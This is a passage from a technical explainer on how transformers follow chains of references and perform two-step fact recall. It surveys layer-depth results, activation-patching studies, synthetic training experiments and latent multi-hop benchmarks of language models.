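Each of these three lookups needs the result of the one before. An attention head can only use results that earlier layers have written, so the lookups need separate layers. A layer before them must copy "a" into the vector at "5" as its address, so that a search for "a" can find "5". With one layer for copying and one for each lookup, a chain of $k$ references takes $k + 1$ layers, or four for this program.

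A network can save a layer if every line runs its own search at the same time as the question does.

| | "5" in "a = 5" | "a" in "b = a" | "b" in "c = b" | "c" in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | has address a | has address b | has address c | |
| After layer 2 | | has fetched a's value, 5 | has fetched "a" | has fetched "b" |
| After layer 3 | | | has fetched 5 | has fetched 5 |

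In layer 3, the question's "c" uses "b" as a pointer and finds the token with address b, which already holds 5. That single lookup covers the last two references in the chain. Each further layer roughly doubles the number of references one lookup can cover.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for a similar task. The network starts at the last letter of a sequence, finds the previous occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this $k$ times. For 16 steps, the formula gives 6 layers instead of 17. Small transformers also learned the task from examples. They managed up to 4 steps with four layers, 8 with five, and 16 with six.

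Depth still limits the length of a chain. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computers is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, unless the network also becomes much wider. Training also doesn't always find the faster method. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models look facts up layer by layer when the facts are in the weights.

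### A transformer trained on small programs

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on programs with 16 assignments and a final line that queries one variable. The variables are letters, the values are digits, and the queried chain has one to four references. The other lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off from the queried one. The researchers made long distractors common so that the model could not rely on choosing the digit at the end of the longest chain.

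The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in two sudden jumps.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | answers with a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | favours the digit in line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | finds the right digit wherever it is |

The shortcut in the second phase is often right because long chains tend to begin in the first lines. Training runs with five other random seeds went through the same phases. The researchers also trained a model on data that left out 10 per cent of the combinations of variables and digits. It did about equally well, so memorised pairs cannot explain the result.

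Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by changing the digit at the start of the queried chain and patching the resulting vectors into the original run, one token and one layer at a time. For the program "b = 8, q = b, z = q" with a question about z, patching changed the answer when applied at the "8" in the early layers, then at the "b" in the second line, then at the "q" in the third, and finally at the question. The digit had therefore moved along the chain. Heads in layers 6 to 9 carried it from line to line, and heads in layer 11 brought it to the last token. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network stores the information in a similar form at each link.

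The tokens on the right of each equals sign also held the two kinds of information needed for such a lookup. The researchers found 10 directions that encoded the digit and 26 that encoded the name of the variable on the left. In lookback terms, the digit is the payload and the variable name is the address. Swapping only the digit directions between programs changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 per cent of the time.

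Patching the digit cannot reveal pointers, because the pointers are the same in both programs. This may be why the researchers could not trace the digit past the halfway point in chains of four references. In the table above, the 5 reaches the question's "c" directly from the second line, so a patch at the third line would miss it. The trained network may skip lines in a similar way.

The network's success with long chains also suggests that it does not always follow references one at a time. When the answer was not in the first two lines, the network remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 references, although it had trained on chains of no more than four. Its 12 layers are too few for 13 lookups in sequence. However, such long chains leave few lines for distractors, which may also have made wrong answers easier to eliminate.

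The shortcut from the second phase never disappeared. When the answer is in line 1 and the chain has several references, the first layer copies the digit straight to the last token. The slower mechanism overrides this shortcut only when needed. This makes the network unexpectedly less reliable when the answer is in line 1. Accuracy for those answers dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, while it stayed high for answers in later lines.

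Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a record of every variable's current value. The best linear probe at the ends of lines recovered only 31 per cent of the assigned values. As in the studies of boxes whose contents change, the network seems to retrieve the values it needs to answer a question without keeping a complete record.

### Two facts in the prompt

Training a network only on such programs strongly favors learning to follow chains. Ordinary language models are trained on far more varied text, and they often fail at even two steps. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama2-7B prompts with invented names, such as a species that belongs to a genus and a genus that belongs to a family, and asked for the family of the species. The model could answer when the prompt contained only these two facts. When the researchers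 added one unrelated pair of facts of the same kind, the probability of the correct answer fell by half, and the model gave the wrong family about the same probability. Without the added pair, the prompt named only one family, so the model could answer correctly without connecting the two facts.

To see how a network might arrive at such a guess, Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on sequences with five two-step chains. Early in training, it also chose evenly among the five possible answers. Given the facts A→B, B→C, D→E and E→F, for example, it would add the items to the right of the arrows (B, C, E and F) and subtract those to the left (A, B, D and E). The intermediate items B and E would cancel out, leaving C and F with equal scores. The network could therefore find the ends of all the chains without following any of them.

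After about 800 training steps, the network suddenly began to answer correctly. Its first layer now copied each item on the left to the item on its right. When asked about A, the network used its second layer to find the copy of A stored with B and retrieve B. In the third layer, it used B as the pointer to retrieve C. The researchers call this the *sequential query mechanism*. It chains two lookups, like the mechanism in the stories about Bob and Carla.

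Llama2-7B could learn to avoid guessing too. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each, it gave the correct answer a high probability even with four distractor chains. A method that only compares two chains should not generalise this way, so the result supports the view that the model looks up the answer. But the researchers inferred this mechanism from the model's answers and did not locate it inside the fine-tuned model.

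Llama2-7B is an old model, but more training data does not quickly solve the problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. The test gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but they lost most of this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in training, because later stages tend to improve existing skills more than they add missing ones.

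These were base models, without the later training that commercial models receive, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. Pretrained models can still chain lookups in some cases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct does so when it tracks beliefs, and gemma-2-2b-it does so when it follows a reflexive pointer. But in those cases, both lookups concern a single event or statement. Combining two separately stated facts seems to be harder.

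Language models show some signs of processing longer chains step by step. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models stories with 2 to 10 family relations and asked how the people at the two ends were related. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching also showed that information about individual relations generally began to move to other tokens in earlier layers when the chain was longer. Both findings are consistent with the models working through the relations in sequence. But the stories contained no distractors, and the patching included cases where the model answered wrongly. The signs were clearer in models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task.

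### Why the mechanism appears suddenly

In both of the small networks, the general method appeared abruptly after a period of shortcuts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues reproduced such a jump in a simulation with only three adjustable numbers. These are $\alpha$ for the strength of the copying step, $\beta$ for the first lookup and $\gamma$ for the second. Let $S(u, M) = e^u/(e^u + M)$ be the attention on the right token when its score is $u$ and $M$ other tokens score zero. The three steps then succeed to the degrees

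$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N),$$

where $N$ depends on the length of the prompt.

If $N$ is 10 and all three numbers start at zero, $w_1$ is 1/11 and $w_2$ is 1/21. Raising $\gamma$ by 1 then raises the right token's score in the second lookup by only 1/231. Training can hardly improve that lookup until the earlier steps work, but then the lookup improves quickly. In the simulation, performance did not change for about 1,000 steps, and then all three numbers rose together.

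Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose another cause. Frequent surface patterns, such as punctuation in code, attract attention early in training and leave little for the tokens that matter. If a token has score $s$ and attention weight $A$, the effect of its score on the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\right).$$

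The factor $A$ makes this signal weak when the token receives little attention. If an equals sign scores 5 points higher than the correct variable and takes nearly all the attention, $A$ for the variable is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. In a small transformer that Zhao and Du trained on synthetic code, accuracy rose rapidly as attention moved from symbols to variables.

Their theory also predicts that a model learns to follow a pointer before it learns to fetch a value directly. For example, the connection from "capital" to "France" should form before the one from "capital" to "Paris". The two explanations are compatible, but the three-number simulation contains no punctuation, so a sudden jump does not require this competition for attention.

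### Symbolic heads in a pretrained model

A pointer can also refer to an abstract role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B prompts such as "cat pen cat, sky jam sky, fox map", where the next word should be "fox". The third word repeats the first in this pattern, called ABA, and the second in another, called ABB. The model completed 95 per cent of such prompts correctly, although the words were random.

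Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* connect the third word of each example to its match and record the match's role, A or B. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* use the predicted role to find the right word in the unfinished example and copy it. They compare this last step to dereferencing, with the role as the pointer.

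They separated roles from words with two kinds of patching. In the first, each example ended with the same word in both prompts, but that word had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Patching the first two groups of heads shifted the answer towards the word that the other rule required. In the second, they kept the rule the same and swapped only the words in the unfinished example, which identified the retrieval heads. Removing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. When they removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get that effect. The outputs of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

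### Which training data produce abstract roles

Li and Webb, whose work on binding tags came up earlier, trained networks from scratch on a similar task. Each prompt had one complete example and two words of another, and most networks were transformers with 12 layers. To test for abstract roles, the researchers averaged the vectors at the third word over many ABA prompts to get $\hat{e}_A$, and over many ABB prompts to get $\hat{e}_B$. In a new ABA prompt, they replaced the vector $z$ at that word, in every layer at once, with

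$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B.$$

The network should now follow the ABB rule, even though the words in the prompt did not change. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which its answer changed to match that rule.

| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
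| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that appear in only one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The result for 200 examples is the least informative, because those networks could not solve new prompts at all. In the experiment with biased words, by contrast, every network answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. If a word always has role A in training, a network can learn this association and ignore the rule. Li and Webb revealed this by reversing the words' roles at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and fully biased data then failed, while those with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

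The number of rules may not explain all of the difference in the table, because the patterns also differed in length. The ten rules used five-word patterns, and the two rules used three-word patterns.

Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, the rate rose sharply if training continued long after that, so limited variety had delayed the abstract roles but not prevented them. A much smaller two-layer network did not go through the shortcut phase. With 50 words, its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it became accurate, compared with 0 per cent for the 12-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

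The binding task described earlier ("Alice friendly Bob tall Bob") needed much less variety. Patching showed that the transformer did the task in two stages. Two heads in the first layer mainly carried the number of the queried pair, and heads in several later layers fetched the attribute. This resembles the retrieval by order that researchers have found in pretrained models.

### From small networks to large ones

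As in the binding task, the architecture mattered little. The flip rate on the ABA and ABB task reached 100 per cent when Li and Webb forced queries, keys and values to share one matrix, and about 90 per cent when they replaced the dot product. It also reached 100 per cent in all five runs of a multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network with no attention. The perceptron took about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

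A multilayer perceptron receives all the words together in fixed positions, so it doesn't need pointers and addresses to find them. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that a network represents roles separately from words, but not that it performs a lookup.

Even the small transformers did not use retrieval heads for this task. The last token's vector held both words of the unfinished example, each in a subspace for its role. Later layers moved the right word into the part of the vector that determines the output, an operation Li and Webb describe as a *rotation*. In a simplified version, the vector holds the pair (fox, map) and the second position determines the output. Under ABB, the network leaves the pair unchanged and answers "map", while under ABA it turns the pair into (map, fox) and answers "fox".

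To test this, they trained a classifier on the last token's vectors under one rule and applied it to the last token's vectors under the other. In the first five layers, the classifier tracked which word had role A. From the eighth layer on, it tracked which word was the correct answer.

A rotation is practical when there are only two candidates and they always appear in the same places. With 20 people and 20 foods, the last token would have to hold every possible answer before selecting one, so fetching a single answer through a pointer would take much less space. The simplicity of the task may therefore explain the missing retrieval heads, though Llama3-70B used them for a similar task after training on much more varied text. Li and Webb suggest that a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies might produce the other heads, but they have not tested this.

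Other findings from small networks have carried over better. Guo, Zhu and colleagues correctly predicted from the three-layer transformer that Llama2-7B would handle more distractors than it had seen in fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu found that the performance of models with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks largely predicted which architectures would do better at up to 8 billion. But both results concern performance, and networks with the same performance can use different mechanisms, as the rotation and the retrieval heads show.

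## Two-step recall of facts stored in the weights

The question "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?" also takes two lookups, but neither fact is in the prompt. To answer "Yoko Ono" without writing out any steps, a model has to retrieve from its weights that John Lennon sang the song and that Lennon was married to Ono, unless it has memorised the answer to the whole question. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the unstated intermediate answer that connects the two facts.

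### How a model recalls a single fact

The prompt "The singer of *Imagine* is" needs only one stored fact. The standard explanation of how a model completes it centres on the feed-forward blocks. Leaving out some details, such a block computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $f$ is a function that largely suppresses weak matches, and the $k_i$ and $v_i$ are fixed vectors in the weights. This resembles attention, but the keys and values are the same for every prompt. If some keys match a vector that represents *Imagine*, the block adds what the model has learned about the song.

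Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to trace this process. Feed-forward blocks add many attributes of the song to the vector at its last token. Information about the relation, "singer of", moves to the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute that matches the relation.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the subject's own vector already holds a sum of all its attributes, and that the feed-forward block only selects the requested one. The paper proves that a single layer can recall $R$ attributes for each of $N$ subjects this way, using vectors whose dimension grows only as $R \log N$.

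Small networks trained on random facts seemed to work this way. The researchers froze a network's feed-forward block and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts. The block retrieved many of the new facts without further training, so it could not have been storing the old ones. When the vectors were too short to hold everything, about four in five wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject.

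The evidence from pretrained models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues could read many attributes from the subject's vector with linear probes. The probes usually worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through the layers. The input embeddings carried a weaker signal, so the layers in between must add or reorganise a lot of information, which is compatible with either account.

### The entity itself as the key

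Two-step recall could repeat this process. Early layers would add "John Lennon" to the vector at "Imagine", attention would carry this information to the last token, and later layers would use it with "spouse" as the key for finding "Yoko Ono".

When a model is asked for the spouse of a song's singer, the intermediate result is a vector that represents the singer, such as John Lennon. If that vector is copied into the same question about another singer's song, the model should still answer "Yoko Ono", because the fact about their marriage is stored in the weights, which are the same in both runs. An in-context pointer such as "second clause" leads instead to whatever the current prompt contains in that position.

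Layer order also matters more for stored facts than for facts in the prompt. A statement in the prompt remains available to attention in every later layer, but a fact stored in the feed-forward block of layer 10 is only available in layer 10. If the model identifies Lennon in layer 20, it can no longer use the facts about him stored in layer 10.

### Early evidence from LLaMA-2

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 questions of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

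To test the first step, the researchers took a layer's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's output matrix to it, as if that layer were the last. This method, the *logit lens*, gives a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They checked whether this probability was higher than in a prompt with another song ("Thriller") or another relation ("a plagiarist of").

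To test the second step, they nudged the same vector in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie Wonder". If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

| Share of questions with the predicted change, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity more probable than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
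| Bridge entity more probable than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Nudge moves the predictions towards the direct question | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. When the comparison used another song, the 7-billion-parameter model passed both tests on up to 46 per cent of the questions, against 25 per cent by chance. If the two results were unrelated, success rates of 71 and 64 per cent would lead to passing both tests about 45 per cent of the time, so success in the first step does not seem to have made success in the second more likely.

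The average also hides large differences between types of question. For example, both steps succeeded consistently for questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president. These tests measure only the direction of each change, so even a tiny effect on the predictions counts as a success.

### When the first step finishes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each step takes place. They started with 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could supply both facts separately.

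Their main tool was *Patchscopes*, which has the model describe its own vectors. The researchers copied a vector from the question into a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the model continued with a description of John Lennon, they concluded that the vector represented him. The table gives the average layer in which each entity first appeared, counting only correctly answered questions where Patchscopes found it.

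| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of its description | Bridge entity, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of its description before the answer appeared at the last token, which fits the two-step route. But at the last token itself, the answer appeared slightly before the bridge entity in three of the six models. The information that reaches the last token may therefore be enough to find Yoko Ono even if Patchscopes can't decode it as "John Lennon".

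Biran and colleagues suggested that models fail when they identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they introduced *back-patching*. They ran the model on a question and saved the vector at one token after a later layer. They then ran the same question again and inserted that vector at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the information passed through the layers in between a second time.

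Patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which of the two tokens was patched. At the last token, it worked best when the vector moved from an upper layer to a lower one, as the explanation predicts.

The percentages are the best case, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes could be luck. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

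The timing data also only partly support the explanation. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

Recalling even a single fact can take most of a network's depth. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on invented biographies and measured how well a decoder could read the requested fact after each layer. In ordinary transformers that had learned about 20,000 people, readability reached half its final level 65 per cent of the way through the layers. In those that had learned about 100,000, it did so 92 per cent of the way through, which would leave almost no layers for a second lookup. But training rewarded only the final output, so nothing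 pushed these networks to recall facts sooner.

### Facts learned in separate documents

A correct answer does not prove that a model took two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Training texts often mention Johansson together with the United States, so a model could give the right answer without finding the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

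Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 chains of made-up facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training also included two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

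All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities could be measured gave the correct city about as low a probability as a city from another test question.

The order of the layers does not seem to be the only obstacle. If facts were spread evenly through the network, they would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent, but it was much lower. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B Instruct by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all layers on the two-step questions, but the answers remained close to chance.

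Next, they rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse internally at the end of the description. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and two-step accuracy did not improve.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. They also correctly answered some questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that had learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala might be asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama 3 8B Instruct recalled the invented fact more than 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent of the time. It answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without written reasoning. No training text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence of two-step recall.

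Balesni and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity is in the wrong form for the second step. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The vector that produces a name may therefore not work for looking up facts about that person.

### A lookup that never learned to use the bridge entity

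Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more specific mismatch of this kind in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and on 273,600 two-step questions. The questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, so the network saw the other 5 per cent only as single facts. They also trained a *looped* version, which runs the same four layers twice instead of having eight different ones.

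| Fact leading to the bridge entity | Fact leading from it to the answer | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in two-step training | used in two-step training | 100% | 100% |
| seen only as a single fact | used in two-step training | learns late in training | 97% |
| used in two-step training | seen only as a single fact | near chance | 97% |
| seen only as a single fact | seen only as a single fact | near chance | 84% |

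The standard network failed whenever its training had not included a question that used the fact about the bridge entity as the second step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. If the training text names John Lennon and asks for his spouse, the lower layers find Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only have to convert this result into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Lennon, so the upper layers would have to look up his spouse, which they have never learned to do.

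For single facts, a linear map could predict the network's final vector almost perfectly from its layer 5 vector, but it did much less well for two-step questions. We would expect this if the upper layers do little more than conversion for single facts. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, using internal vectors as inputs and no two-step questions. Accuracy improved substantially, which is stronger evidence for their explanation.

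The same pattern may account for Balesni and colleagues' results. Their test chains correspond to the last row of the table, since the models had seen each fact only on its own. Training layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces put those facts in the right part of the network, but the model still learned them from prompts that named the person. The questions about Nadia are closer to the second row. The fact about her was new, but during pretraining the model may have inferred from context that a language was Scala and then used facts about it, though nobody has checked this.

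If the upper layers need their own way to look up a fact, the network may have to store it twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether it does by measuring how much information small transformers could hold. Suppose each of $N$ people has $R$ relations to other people. Excluding the names, the possible strategies need the following storage.

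| Strategy | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and reuse it for both steps | $NR\log_2 N$ | 0.17 million |
| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | $2NR\log_2 N$ | 0.34 million |
| Memorise every two-step answer separately | $NR^2\log_2 N$ | 2.9 million |

Assuming that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, as earlier work had estimated, the performance of Johnston and colleagues' networks fitted the second strategy best. When the networks wrote out the intermediate step, their performance fitted the first. Some very small networks memorised each two-step answer separately, although combining facts would have worked better.

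The evidence for double storage is indirect. Johnston and colleagues measured closer to 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts, and probes did not find the intermediate answers inside the networks. But the networks' ability to answer new questions also matched the second strategy, which requires training to include each fact in the step where the network will use it.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that answering without written steps requires extra resources of this kind. One of their constructions for $k$ steps uses $k$ layers, each with a lookup table for all $NR$ facts. Another keeps every possible $k$-step answer in the subject's vector, whose size must grow as $R^k \log N$. If the network can write down each intermediate entity, a single layer is enough, because each written name starts a new lookup from the beginning.

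Zhang and colleagues' looped network also avoids the second copy, but does so by sending the bridge entity back through the same weights. Sharing the layers also made the network represent an inferred entity much like a named one. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, rose from about 0 to 0.81. Accuracy improved less with text based on real facts and a Llama-style network, reaching 74 per cent in the third case in the table and 62 per cent in the fourth.

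Back-patching resembles one extra loop, but the pretrained models that Biran and colleagues studied had no shared layers to make the form of later layers' vectors match the form that earlier layers can use. If the two forms were completely different, the earlier layers should rarely have been able to use the returned vector. Back-patching's successes suggest that pretraining on varied text at least partly aligns the two forms.

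### Does the bridge entity always come first?

Looped networks also provide the clearest evidence that a model can follow a long chain of stored facts in order. Massoli and colleagues studied a network that runs a block of four layers six times. Each prompt names a starting entity and a series of relations, such as the spouse of the teacher of someone's employer. Linear probes could read the intermediate entities in the order of the chain as the loops progressed.

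To test whether the network uses these entities, Massoli and colleagues replaced the part of a vector that represents one of them. They took the replacement from a chain that began elsewhere but ended with the same relations. When they did this in loops 2 to 5 of ten-step questions, the network gave the answer that followed from the new entity 79 to 97 per cent of the time. Random replacements of the same size had far less effect.

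They also replaced the vector with one from a chain that had reached the *same* entity by a different route. The network still gave the original answer more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The vector therefore represents the entity in a form that hardly depends on how the network found it, as expected of a key for looking up facts in the weights.

Ordinary pretrained models do not always show the same order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using real-world questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared earlier as the number of steps increased.

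| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the starting entity's last token | Answer, at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

These figures are the average first layers at which each entity or answer was readable, for questions that the model answered correctly. On four-step questions, the answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity, so the model cannot always identify the entities one by one. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

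Their result does not contradict Biran and colleagues, because they found no inversion in two-step questions. The conflict with the looped network probably comes from differences between the tasks. Massoli and colleagues' facts were arbitrary, so the wording of a question gave no clue to its answer. A real question whose answer is a continent has few possible answers, and one of them may appear in an early layer as a guess. Liu and colleagues required the model to be able to recall every fact in a chain, but this does not rule out a guess at the final answer.

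An answer that can be read from an early layer may also have little influence on the output. When Liu and colleagues disrupted early layers at the last few tokens, the probability of the correct answer fell markedly in GPT-J, the weaker model. In Llama 3 8B, it fell much less than when they disrupted the starting entity. So the stronger model seems to depend more on what it computes from the starting entity, even though its early layers can represent a likely answer at the end of the prompt.

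Allen-Zhu found that models with up to 8 billion parameters did poorly on a two-step test, but the test stated every fact in the prompt, so the results do not settle this disagreement.

### Results from more recent models

Large commercial models can now answer some two-step questions for which a shortcut is unlikely. Around the start of 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported tests in which models had to answer such questions immediately, without writing out their reasoning. One example was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and training texts are unlikely to connect the two directly.

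| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

A three-step question requires the model to connect facts twice. If each connection succeeded independently at the two-step rate, the two models would answer about 36 and 10 per cent of the three-step questions respectively, which is close to the actual results. Newer models have replaced both, but a later release is not necessarily better at this task, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

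Accuracy alone does not show whether these models find the bridge entity first. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of the older Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both two-step recall and shortcuts straight from the question to the answer inside the model.

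## What patching experiments can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for pointers comes from experiments in which researchers replace a state inside a model and the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. This shows that something in the state influences the answer. To conclude that the model uses the hypothesised variable, researchers also have to rule out other variables that could account for the change. They need reason to think that the state affects the answer in the patched run the same way it does in an ordinary run, and that the result holds for prompts they did not test.

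### Two causal models that pass the same test

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether a formula about six tokens is true. The formula has the form "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a claim that two of the tokens are the same or a claim that they differ. This is logically equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", so the network could compute it either way, and we could not tell which from its answers without patching.

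Suppose one internal state holds an intermediate result, which could be "A and B" in the first algorithm and "A or C" in the second. The table shows what to expect under each algorithm when a researcher copies this state from a counterfactual run into the original run.

| A, B, C in the original | A, B, C in the counterfactual | Answer if the state holds "A and B" | Answer if the state holds "A or C" |
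|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false | true, true, false | true | true |
| false, true, false | true, false, false | false | true |
| false, false, false | true, true, false | true | false |

The original answer is "false" in every row. Both algorithms predict the same result in the first row, so a successful swap there supports them equally, however often researchers repeat it. The other two rows can distinguish the algorithms because their predictions differ. Both rows are useful, since a swap that had no effect would also leave the answer "false" and could be mistaken for evidence for whichever algorithm predicts no change in that row.

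Li and colleagues found a state in this network that behaves almost exactly like "A and B", and concluded that the network follows the first algorithm.

Research on binding had the same problem. Researchers could detect the lexical and reflexive mechanisms only by using prompts where these mechanisms would give different answers from retrieval by order. Even such prompts can rule out only the alternative mechanisms that researchers have thought of.

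### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Researchers often swap only a few directions within a vector. *Distributed alignment search* finds these directions by training, adjusting them until swaps produce the answers the causal model predicts. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that this method can find a direction the model does not normally use.

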